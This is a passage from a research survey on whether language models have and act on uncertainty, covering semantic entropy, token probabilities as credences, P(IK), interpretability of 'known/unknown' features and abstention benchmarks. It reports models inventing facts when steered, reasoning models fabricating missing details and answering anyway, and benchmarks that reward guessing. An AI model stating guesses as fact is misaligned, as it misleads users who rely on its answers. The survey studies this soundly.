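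*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this limitation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached between 0.77 and 0.92. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all five runs, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

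This shows that uncertainty and error are different, but not that semantic entropy fails to measure uncertainty, since people can also be sure of a myth. A measure that did well on TruthfulQA might be detecting false answers that the model was sure of.

Results also vary with the subject and the model. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, used about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options. The models answered with the number of an option, which largely avoids the problem of different wordings. The researchers then tested how well the entropy of the answer predicted mistakes, and obtained these AUC values:

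| Model | All questions | Biology | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts mistakes well when a question needs knowledge and little reasoning. In mathematics, the connection vanishes only for some models, though they state it as a general result in their abstract. For the largest model, Qwen 72B, entropy was about as informative in mathematics as it was for Phi-4 in biology. These models are early by current standards, so the numbers may not hold for newer ones.

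A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half, which gives a semantic entropy of 1 bit. If it always answers correctly once the user says whether she means the country or the US state, the whole bit came from the ambiguity and none from doubt about either capital. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this kind of uncertainty by how much a clarification reduces the entropy. The paper recommends that researchers treat an unclear request as a reason to ask the user a question, and not only as a reason to withhold an answer.

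Semantic entropy is also measured across many runs. In any one run the model gives one answer, and the other answers it could have given need not affect what it does. An engineer could build a system that runs the model ten times, computes the semantic entropy, and adds a warning or searches the web when the result is high. The whole system might be uncertain by Rosa's standard, even if the model inside it was not.

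### What the probabilities are probabilities of

Grouping answers by meaning does not solve a more basic problem. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that a model's output probabilities are usually not meant to match the probabilities of events.

They use the example of a biased coin. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, there are at least three sensible probabilities for a model to give the word "heads":

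- A model that imitates text should produce "heads" as often as writers do in such a context, which may reflect a habit of mentioning heads.
- A model that has to predict the toss should always produce "heads", because this gives it the best chance of being right.
- A model that reports the outcomes of many tosses it has information about should produce "heads" 60 percent of the time.

The output probability matches the coin only in the last case. Companies first train models to imitate text and then to give good answers, and neither kind of training reliably produces this match. Wagner and Abend cite research in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write something as obvious as that a banana is yellow. Training for good answers rewards particular responses, which favors putting most of the probability on the best one. Developers usually limit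 this by adding a penalty for moving too far from what the model learned earlier.

On this view, it is a "category error" to call a model overconfident because it produces an answer with a probability of 0.95 but is right only 70 percent of the time. In one example, one model states a person's date of birth flatly, and another gives the same date but says it is not sure. If that date is the best guess available, both models should produce it every time. The hedge is about how likely the date is to be right, so it does not conflict with a high probability of producing it.

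Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about chance, such as flipping a coin or picking a card, and collected five responses to each. They then repeated the prompts with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random". Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost 1. GPT-4.1 always rolled a 4, with a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. Asked to pick a card uniformly at random, the DeepSeek model picked the seven of hearts every time, with a probability of 0.994.

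Both models could state the correct odds in conversation. If token probabilities were degrees of belief, GPT-4.1's probability of 0.96 for "4" would mean it was almost certain that a die would land on 4, even though it also said the chance was one in six. More plausibly, the 0.96 is not a degree of belief about a die. Similarly, a person who always says "heads" when asked to make up the result of a coin toss need not believe that coins always land heads.

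The experiment is weaker evidence about factual questions. In the experiment, there is no coin for the model to be right or wrong about, and no answer is better than another, whereas a model that answers "Canberra" may be drawing on information about Australia. The results in biology suggest that token probabilities often contain some of that information. But a number can carry information about the chance of a mistake without being a credence, as a thermometer reading carries information about whether someone is ill.

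Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write a probability, such as "There is a 60 percent chance of heads." A model that aims for accuracy should then write 60 rather than round it up to 100. In the conference abstract for *Express Your Doubts*, they call this the only theoretically sound method, though in the full text they make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. They acknowledge that the probabilities models write are often poorly calibrated, but they see this as a limitation of current models that further training could reduce, not a flaw in the method.

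They show where to look for a model's estimate of a probability, but a written estimate is not necessarily a credence either, because a model could learn which numbers usually accompany which kinds of question. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues that people take a model's hedges as expressing a degree of belief, when the hedges result from training that minimizes errors and rewards language people prefer. That is a good reason not to take the hedges at face value, but such training might also produce states that work like degrees of belief.

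### What researchers mean, and whether they can measure it

Scientists who publish these measurements often describe a model as "confident" or "uncertain". In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists generally mean this literally and intend to describe real credences of the same kind that people have. This is a claim about what the scientists mean, and it could be true even if no model has ever had a credence.

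They reject the idea that "confident" is just shorthand for a high token probability, because scientists say that models are confident in claims about the world and not only about the next token. They also reject the idea that scientists only want to extract useful numbers from a model, because many scientists say they want models to be honest about their own confidence. Some also warn that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, which makes sense as a warning only if imitating confidence differs from having it.

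Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they think the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, because models learn to imitate people who have credences. A better argument would be that credences best explain something a model can do, such as finding its way around an environment described in text. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this ability. Researchers can also use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model has information about truth, but the information need not come in degrees, and a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief.

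Even if models do have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods would find them. A model that answers "75%" when asked how confident it is could have given a different number by chance. This objection is not decisive on its own, since the average of many noisy answers can still be accurate. But the spread of answers to a repeated question depends on sampling settings that belong to the operator and not to the model, such as the temperature and whether the program ignores unlikely tokens.

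Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, because this reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why how often a model gives each answer should reflect its credences. Wagner and Abend's coin example strengthens this worry, because a model that always gives its best guess will give the same answer every time, whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.99.

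Keeling and Street also look for a rule that would turn token probabilities into a credence. Imagine asking a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and finding that it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.15 and "Triangle" 0.05. The rules they consider give different results:

| Rule for the credence that he did | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Sure" is also an affirmative answer. |
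| Add up the affirmative answers | 0.60 | The credences that he did and that he didn't add up to only 0.80. |
| Divide the affirmative answers by the total for affirmative and negative ones | 0.75 | "Probably" also expresses an opinion, but the rule ignores it. |

There is no obvious way to include "Probably", because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. Wagner and Abend raise the same difficulty for semantic entropy, where it is unclear whether "probably heads" should be grouped with "heads". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the numbers without changing the question's meaning.

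These objections undermine any simple formula for converting token probabilities into a credence. They do less damage to the idea that token probabilities, taken with other evidence, tell us something about a credence. Psychologists have no formula that turns a person's hesitation, bets and tone of voice into one number, but they can still learn something about her confidence from all of them.

### Whether the answers mean anything

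All of this assumes that "It is Paris" is about Paris when a language model outputs it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack them.

Much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests on ambiguity. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" and means an animal, but everyone else can see a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. They think that what she said is still false, because her intention determines what "bat" means here. They extend the point to words that are not obviously ambiguous. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and countless conventions could have governed them, so a speaker's intentions must also determine which convention applies. "There is something in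 the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

They give two reasons for thinking that models lack such intentions. Models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to, and their training and way of processing information do not produce the required attitudes. They also reject two replies. One is that a model can borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers, as someone can refer to Aristotle without having met him. The other is that the relations among a model's concepts are enough to give them meaning. They accept that people can learn true things from the outputs, though they think the outputs only seem to have meaning.

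If they are right, grouping a model's answers by meaning sorts them by how people would understand them. The 0.7 for Paris would then describe readers' interpretation of the text as much as it describes the model.

A functionalist will question the claim that models lack intentions. On this view, an intention is any state that plays a certain role, so a model's training can't by itself show that it has none. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that anyone who concludes that a model only predicts tokens, on the grounds that its developers first trained it to do so, commits the "redescription fallacy." Later training changes what the model does, and a learning objective doesn't fully describe the system it produces. When a model writes about a bat, researchers could check whether some internal state distinguishes the animal from the baseball bat and guides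 the rest of the text. If changing that state made the model write about baseball instead of caves, the functionalist would have some reason to say that the model had meant the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that such a state still has no connection with actual bats. The two sides disagree about what gives a state its content, and experiments on the model's internal workings cannot settle that. The functionalist can also point out that uncertainty does not depend on meaningful speech. A rat waiting for a reward has a signal that tracks its chance of being right, yet it produces no sentences. So a model could be uncertain even if its sentences were meaningless, but its internal states would still have to be about something, and its lack of contact with the world puts that in question too.

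### What would support calling a model uncertain

For a functionalist, the question becomes whether some state of the model behaves enough like a credence. The objections above suggest several tests.

A credence should be coherent across different ways of asking. If a model's apparent credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 0.7, it should stay close to 0.7 when the question is reworded or translated, and the model's credence that Canberra is not the capital should be close to 0.3. A model that represents Canberra as being in the Australian Capital Territory should also assign at least as high a probability to the capital being in the territory as to its being Canberra. People's answers also shift with wording and context, so a fair standard would be for the model to be about as coherent as people are, rather than perfectly coherent.

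The number should also be stable when only irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options or an unrelated sentence before the question. But a model can be stable without having credences, for example by giving every claim 0.7. So the number should also respond to evidence, rising if the user quotes an atlas that lists Canberra as the capital, and rising less if the user quotes an anonymous comment that says the same.

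Finally, the state has to affect behavior. A model with a lower credence should be more willing to hedge, check a source, or change its answer when someone objects. A correlation would not be enough, because hard questions might lead to both low probabilities and hedged answers without one causing the other. Millière and Buckner describe a better method from research on grammar. Scientists erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A similar experiment could lower the state that supposedly represents confidence while keeping the question the same. If the model then wrote "I think" more often but relied on the answer as heavily as before, the state would control only the wording. If the model also checked the answer and made a plan that allowed for a mistake, we would have much better reason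 to call the state uncertainty.

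## Whether language models register what they do not know

When a language model writes that it can't answer a question, it may be using an internal state that differs between facts it can and can't recall, or it may only have learned which questions people find hard and which names are rare. Similarly, a student who predicts that she will fail an exam question might have searched her memory and found nothing, or she might have noticed that it is the last question, where teachers tend to put the hard ones. Anyone in the room could predict her failure for the second reason. To find out which explanation fits language models, researchers have looked inside them for a state that tracks what they can recall, altered it, and compared it with what the models report about themselves.

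### Predicting whether a model knows

An early attempt came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first showed models their own answers and asked how likely each answer was to be true. As they point out, this is a question about the world, and the models could not distinguish words they had written from words someone else had supplied. The researchers therefore trained models to produce another number, P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. The training had several steps:

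1. A model answered each of many trivia questions 30 times.
2. The researchers marked the answers. If 20 of the 30 were right, the correct prediction for that question was 20/30, or about 0.67.
3. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this number from the question alone.
4. They tested the predictions on new trivia questions, and then on other tasks.

The table gives AUC values for their largest model, which had 52 billion weights. These values measure how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from ones it usually got wrong.

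| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing stories | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, but only a little with stories and word problems. Calibration carried over less well. On new tasks the predictions were mostly too low, and for stories they were low whether or not the model could answer.

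P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18 percent when the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78 percent, without further training, when they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. An estimate of one's own chances of answering correctly should behave this way, but an observer who saw the article would also raise her estimate of the model's chances.

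Kadavath and colleagues recognized this problem and compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. In a set of trivia questions, there were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the same group of questions the higher average score. Instead, A gave its own group an average of 0.46 and B's group 0.41, while B gave its own group 0.48 and A's group 0.41.

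Even this small difference has another explanation. Each model had trained on its own results, so it could have learned that it tended to do well on, say, geography. Someone else could learn that from the same results. The researchers therefore also trained each model to predict the other's results. This allows a more direct comparison:

advantage of self-access = (accuracy of A's predictions about A) − (accuracy of B's predictions about A)

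The comparison is fair only if B is about as capable as A and learns from the same record of A's successes and failures. If A still predicts itself better, it is probably using something that B lacks.

Both models predicted A's results with an AUC of 0.863, but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). B may have been slightly better at learning this kind of prediction in general, which would hide an advantage for A in the first comparison and exaggerate B's in the second. Averaging the two differences removes this effect and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting its own results. This is weak evidence of self-access, and it comes from models that are now very old.

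More recent work avoids the special training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately and tell it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They measure the probability of "Yes" before the model generates a word. Their full method also calculates this probability from earlier layers and nearby tokens, then takes an average that gives most weight to the last layer and last token.

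With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method had an AUC of 0.72 on trivia, 0.63 on science questions and 0.67 on math word problems. It took 0.3 seconds per word problem, while semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, took about 150 seconds and did worse. Even a warning that is often wrong can help a system decide when to look something up, if it is fast.

Chen and colleagues did not control for difficulty in these comparisons, and their results on word problems give some reason for concern. On those problems, a simpler measure based on the entropy of the model's token predictions did about as well for Qwen as asking the model about its abilities, and much better for the smallest model (0.64 against 0.54). On trivia, however, asking Qwen about its abilities gave 0.72 and the entropy measure gave 0.59. The "Yes" probability therefore contains some information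 about trivia that the entropy measure misses, though another model might be able to supply it by judging how obscure each question was.

### Features for known and unknown names

P(IK) shows that a model can learn to predict its successes, but not what it uses to do so. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into patterns that are easier to interpret:

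activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. The autoencoder may have many thousands of features, but for any one token nearly all the *a*'s are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that makes it active.

The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they searched for features that were active almost only on one group. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, and they did so for all four kinds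 of name.

To see whether these features did anything, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's pattern to the activations while the model processed a question:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *d*

Adding the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost every question, including questions about famous players. Removing the model's ability to produce that pattern made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" pattern made the model slightly less likely to refuse and sometimes led it to invent facts. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but with the "known" pattern added, it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

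The features also affect how the model recalls facts before it produces an answer. In these models, early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later components called attention heads retrieve facts from that token. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" pattern made those heads draw less on the name, even when the name was famous.

The researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film. It leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and altering the features shifted its answers only slightly. The model resembles the three- and four-year-olds whose actions reflected their ignorance more accurately than their reports did.

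An "unknown name" feature could be detecting names that are obscure to people in general, which would support the rival explanation, or names that are unfamiliar to the model because its training text rarely or never included them. Unfamiliarity of the second kind is a fact about the model itself, and people often judge their own ignorance in a similar way, as when someone realizes that she has never heard of a town. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, as they should be if they track the model's own familiarity. The test would have been stronger if it had used only songs that were famous by the time it was run.

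They also found a feature that helped predict whether a chat model was about to answer wrongly, with an AUC of 0.73. But in ordinary text, this feature was active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, or that the police had not disclosed a man's condition. It seems to represent that something is unknown or undisclosed, regardless of who lacks the information. Such a feature can help predict mistakes without representing the model's own ignorance.

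### A default of not answering

Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular word. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name Haiku does not recognize, the process is roughly this:

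1. The format of a conversation with a user activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favor naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features have more influence, so Haiku apologizes and declines.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and Haiku writes "Basketball". Haiku therefore refuses by default, and a familiar name switches the refusal off. This default depends on the conversational format. When the researchers removed that format and gave Haiku the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote that he played pickleball.

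The researchers then altered the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Strengthen "known answer" | Haiku names an apparently random sport, sometimes chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Weaken "known answer" | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strengthen "unknown name" | Haiku still does not refuse |
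| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Haiku makes up an answer instead of declining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Haiku eventually declines instead of giving a false answer |

In the last case, a misfire led Haiku to give a false answer without any intervention. Karpathy is a well-known researcher in deep learning, the field that produced language models, and Haiku credited him with a famous paper in that field that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognized his name, and they suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. Haiku then stated a plausible guess as fact. With Batson, a less familiar researcher, the features for declining stayed active and Haiku said it could not name a paper.

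The mechanism therefore seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, when it should respond to whether Haiku can recall what the user asked for. Familiarity is usually a good guide, because a model that recognizes a name can probably recall some facts about the person, but it fails when the user asks for one the model can't recall.

The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and strengthening "unknown name" did not produce the refusal they had expected for Jordan.

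This pathway can also produce "I don't know" when the model is able to answer. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar describes telling Haiku to act as a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, because features for children's speech had activated the pathway. Without the instruction, it answered correctly.

A feature for hard problems fed into the same pathway. It was not active when Haiku, playing a preschooler, gave the square root of 25, but when the researchers activated it there, Haiku became more likely to refuse. This is the best direct evidence for the rival explanation, since a judgment about the problem contributed to a statement about the speaker. However, the feature was also active when Haiku played a graduate student and answered correctly, so difficulty alone was not enough to make it refuse.

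### Why certainty can be the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) found almost the opposite default in another model, the small open model Qwen3-4B. The study gave it short stories with missing information. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should answer that it is.

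When the information was complete, the model consistently and correctly expressed certainty. When the information was incomplete, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases if it answered in words, 27 percent if it could choose "I don't know", and 80 percent if it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On that scale, it gave the top rating almost regardless of the story.

The researchers then looked for features that pushed the model toward words like "is" or toward words like "might". Certainty came from a broad group of features active in both kinds of story, while uncertainty depended on a small, separate group. When the model wrongly defaulted to "is", fewer of the uncertainty features were active than usual, and those that were active were weaker.

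Interventions supported this explanation. Switching off the 20 most important uncertainty features reduced the model's correct uncertain answers from 99 percent to zero. Switching off the corresponding certainty features had no effect on its correct certain ones. When the researchers strengthened the uncertainty features in cases the model had got wrong, the results depended on how it had to answer:

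| Form of answer | Overconfident errors | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

A state that controls the use of "might" can therefore have almost no influence on the numbers a model gives for its confidence. This is a problem, at least in this model, for the proposal that written probabilities are the right place to look for a model's confidence. But the corrections don't show that strengthening the features would improve accuracy overall, because the researchers strengthened them only where they already knew the model had been too confident. They also studied only one model and did not let it reason before answering.

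Mazzaccara and colleagues' result does not necessarily conflict with the Claude result. Haiku had to recall facts about a person, while Qwen had to recognize what a story left open, and the two models were trained differently.

The stories also do not test whether a model can access its own state. Any careful reader can see that the pencil might be in the red box, so the model can answer correctly without consulting that state. The same features produce both "might" and "I don't know" here, and both responses could mean only that the story leaves the pencil's location open. A model can thus have an internal signal of uncertainty, and even use it to write about itself, without monitoring its own knowledge.

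### Games that reward self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts animal tests in which a subject can decline a hard trial, to avoid relying on what models write about their own confidence. Ackerman first asked a model a set of questions outside the game. In the Delegate Game, the model then either answers each of those questions or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. The model also sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. If it can use its own confidence, it should answer the questions it got right the first time and pass on the ones it got wrong.

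A model could also do this by passing on every question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for the subject, the question's length, and human ratings of difficulty where these existed. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control tests the rival explanation most directly, because it checks whether the model's choices reflect anything beyond its judgment of how hard the question is for other people.

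Many models still showed a small effect. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between earlier success and the choice to answer was never above about 0.3 after these controls. Even at 0.3, earlier success accounts for only about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in the models' choices.

Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of their original answers. The correlation with this entropy reached almost 0.5, accounting for about 25 percent of the remaining variation. A model can't look up its token probabilities while choosing a word, because it calculates them last, but an earlier internal signal could influence both the probabilities and the choice.

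Some models rarely passed a question to a teammate, even one with a perfect record. Like the capuchins, they may have had a signal of uncertainty but seldom acted on it. Newer models tended to do better in Ackerman's tests. The latest of these tests used models from August 2025, so current models may do better than the small effects suggest.

His controls account only for the difficulty they measure. For example, a question may be hard because it resembles an easier one, and controlling for length and subject would miss this. A stronger test would also control for how uncertain a second, equally capable model is about the same question. If the second model's uncertainty predicted the first model's choices as well as the first model's own uncertainty did, there would be little reason to think the first model was using information about its own state.

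The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman showed models a question they had answered before, but not the answer they had given. He told them, truthfully or not, that the answer had been wrong and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would normally answer and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers simply because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this by telling them instead that their earlier response had been lost. If a model changes its answer at a rate of *b* in this neutral version and *c* in the game, its score is:

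score = (*c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose a model changes 30 percent of its answers when told that they were lost, and 65 percent when told that they were wrong. This 35-point improvement is half of the 70 points possible, so the model scores 0.5.

Some recent models had modest success, but some seemed to use strategies that did not depend on predicting their own answers. None of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain the results of OpenAI's GPT models. The models that did well in this game did not always do well in the Delegate Game, which suggests that sensing whether one knows an answer and predicting what one would answer are different abilities.

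### Neurofeedback and planted concepts

Other researchers ask models about their internal states and check the reports against measurements. In human neurofeedback, a person sees a live measure of her brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). The model sees examples labeled by how strongly some internal pattern was active, then has to label a new one. In another version, it has to produce the pattern itself. It learns from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Ji-An and colleagues report that models can often do both tasks. The researchers leave judgments of confidence for future work.

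These results are vulnerable to the same objection as P(IK). If the pattern is stronger in cheerful sentences, a model could label new sentences correctly by noticing which ones are cheerful, and so could a person who knew nothing about its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026) similarly argues that Ji-An and colleagues did not ensure "privileged access", meaning that the model had information about its state that an outsider could not get from the text. Superficial strategies might therefore explain the models' success at controlling their states.

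If a model reports its beliefs only by matching patterns in the text, changing its internal state without changing the text should not affect its reports. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with Gemma and Llama models, which had to report which of their internal beliefs was dominant. The intervention changed their reports, which the paper describes as preliminary evidence of monitoring.

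In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a related method called concept injection. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Like the Gemma and Llama experiment, this has an advantage over comparing one model's predictions with another's, because a second model that sees only the conversation cannot detect the change.

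Even then, a model whose report changes may not be reporting on itself. Adding a pattern for cheerfulness may make a neutral sentence seem cheerful to the model, which then labels the sentence cheerful. The altered state would cause the report, but the model would represent only the sentence, not its own state. This resembles Carruthers's point that an animal's ignorance can cause a question that is not about that ignorance.

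Noticing a planted concept is also different from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added the "unknown" pattern to a famous name and asked the model whether it was sure it knew the person. An outside observer, seeing the same name, would have expected the same confident "yes". The model became slightly less inclined to say "yes", so a signal of its own unfamiliarity had some influence on its answer. But the pattern might have made the person seem obscure to everyone, not just unfamiliar to the model. Researchers could test this by also asking the model how many other people would recognize the name. If the pattern made the model less likely to say it knew the person but didn't change that estimate, the model would be distinguishing its own ignorance from the name's obscurity.

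## Whether language models act on their uncertainty

A language model could have a good internal signal of what it doesn't know and still answer every question with the same assurance. Researchers can test what it does without looking inside it. It can hedge an answer, abstain, ask for more information, check its work, and keep or change an answer when someone objects. Which of these count as evidence of doubt depends on what doubt is:

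| Account of doubt | Behavior that would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Less than full confidence | Any of these, if the model does it more as its confidence in the answer falls |
| A belief that one might be wrong | A hedge or a check that comes from representing this particular answer as possibly false |
| A state that halts action and starts inquiry | Abstaining, asking and checking in response to signs of error; a hedge alone counts for little |
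| An attitude toward an open question | Asking and checking that stop once the model has an answer |
| A belief that one cannot tell | Abstaining because of that belief |

A changed answer is weak evidence of doubt on all of these accounts, because the model may only be agreeing with the user. Keeping an answer doesn't rule out doubt either. A woman who believes her stove is off may still doubt it enough to go home and check, and she keeps her belief when she finds it off.

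### Questions that have no answer

Suppose a user writes that her vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for her dog, and asks how much to give him. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a model should ask for the weight instead of naming a dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and tests 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have answers nobody knows. Others rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or ask for an opinion.

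The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. No model did well on every set of questions. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, though the largest had about 50 times as many weights as the smallest.

The researchers also studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. In some tests, the researchers deleted everything in a problem except the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer.

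More time to think did not help. As the researchers raised one model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, it got more of the answerable problems right, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

The chains of reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which reasoning models can tell internally, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This uncertainty could be doubt on Moon's account if the model represents its answer as possibly wrong. It is weak evidence of doubt on Peirce's and Lee's accounts, which tie doubt to its effects, because a model that writes "the weight is missing" and then names a dose has answered despite the problem.

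*AbstentionBench* can't separate the accounts much further, because Kirichenko and colleagues count a caveat, a request for clarification and a plain "I don't know" all as abstention. A model can also pass most of the test by detecting defective questions, which doesn't require it to monitor its own knowledge. Some failures may also result from how the model interprets its task. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the researchers added an instruction describing when to abstain.

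### Why guessing pays

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question will usually guess if a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers put language models in the same position. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns on average:

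expected score = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

At a confidence of 0.6, a guess earns 0.6 points on average when errors carry no penalty, so guessing is better than abstaining. If each error loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. In general, it should guess only when its confidence *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for an error. This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

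Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". Even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to compare models and choose training methods, so a method that makes a model more willing to admit ignorance can appear to make the model worse.

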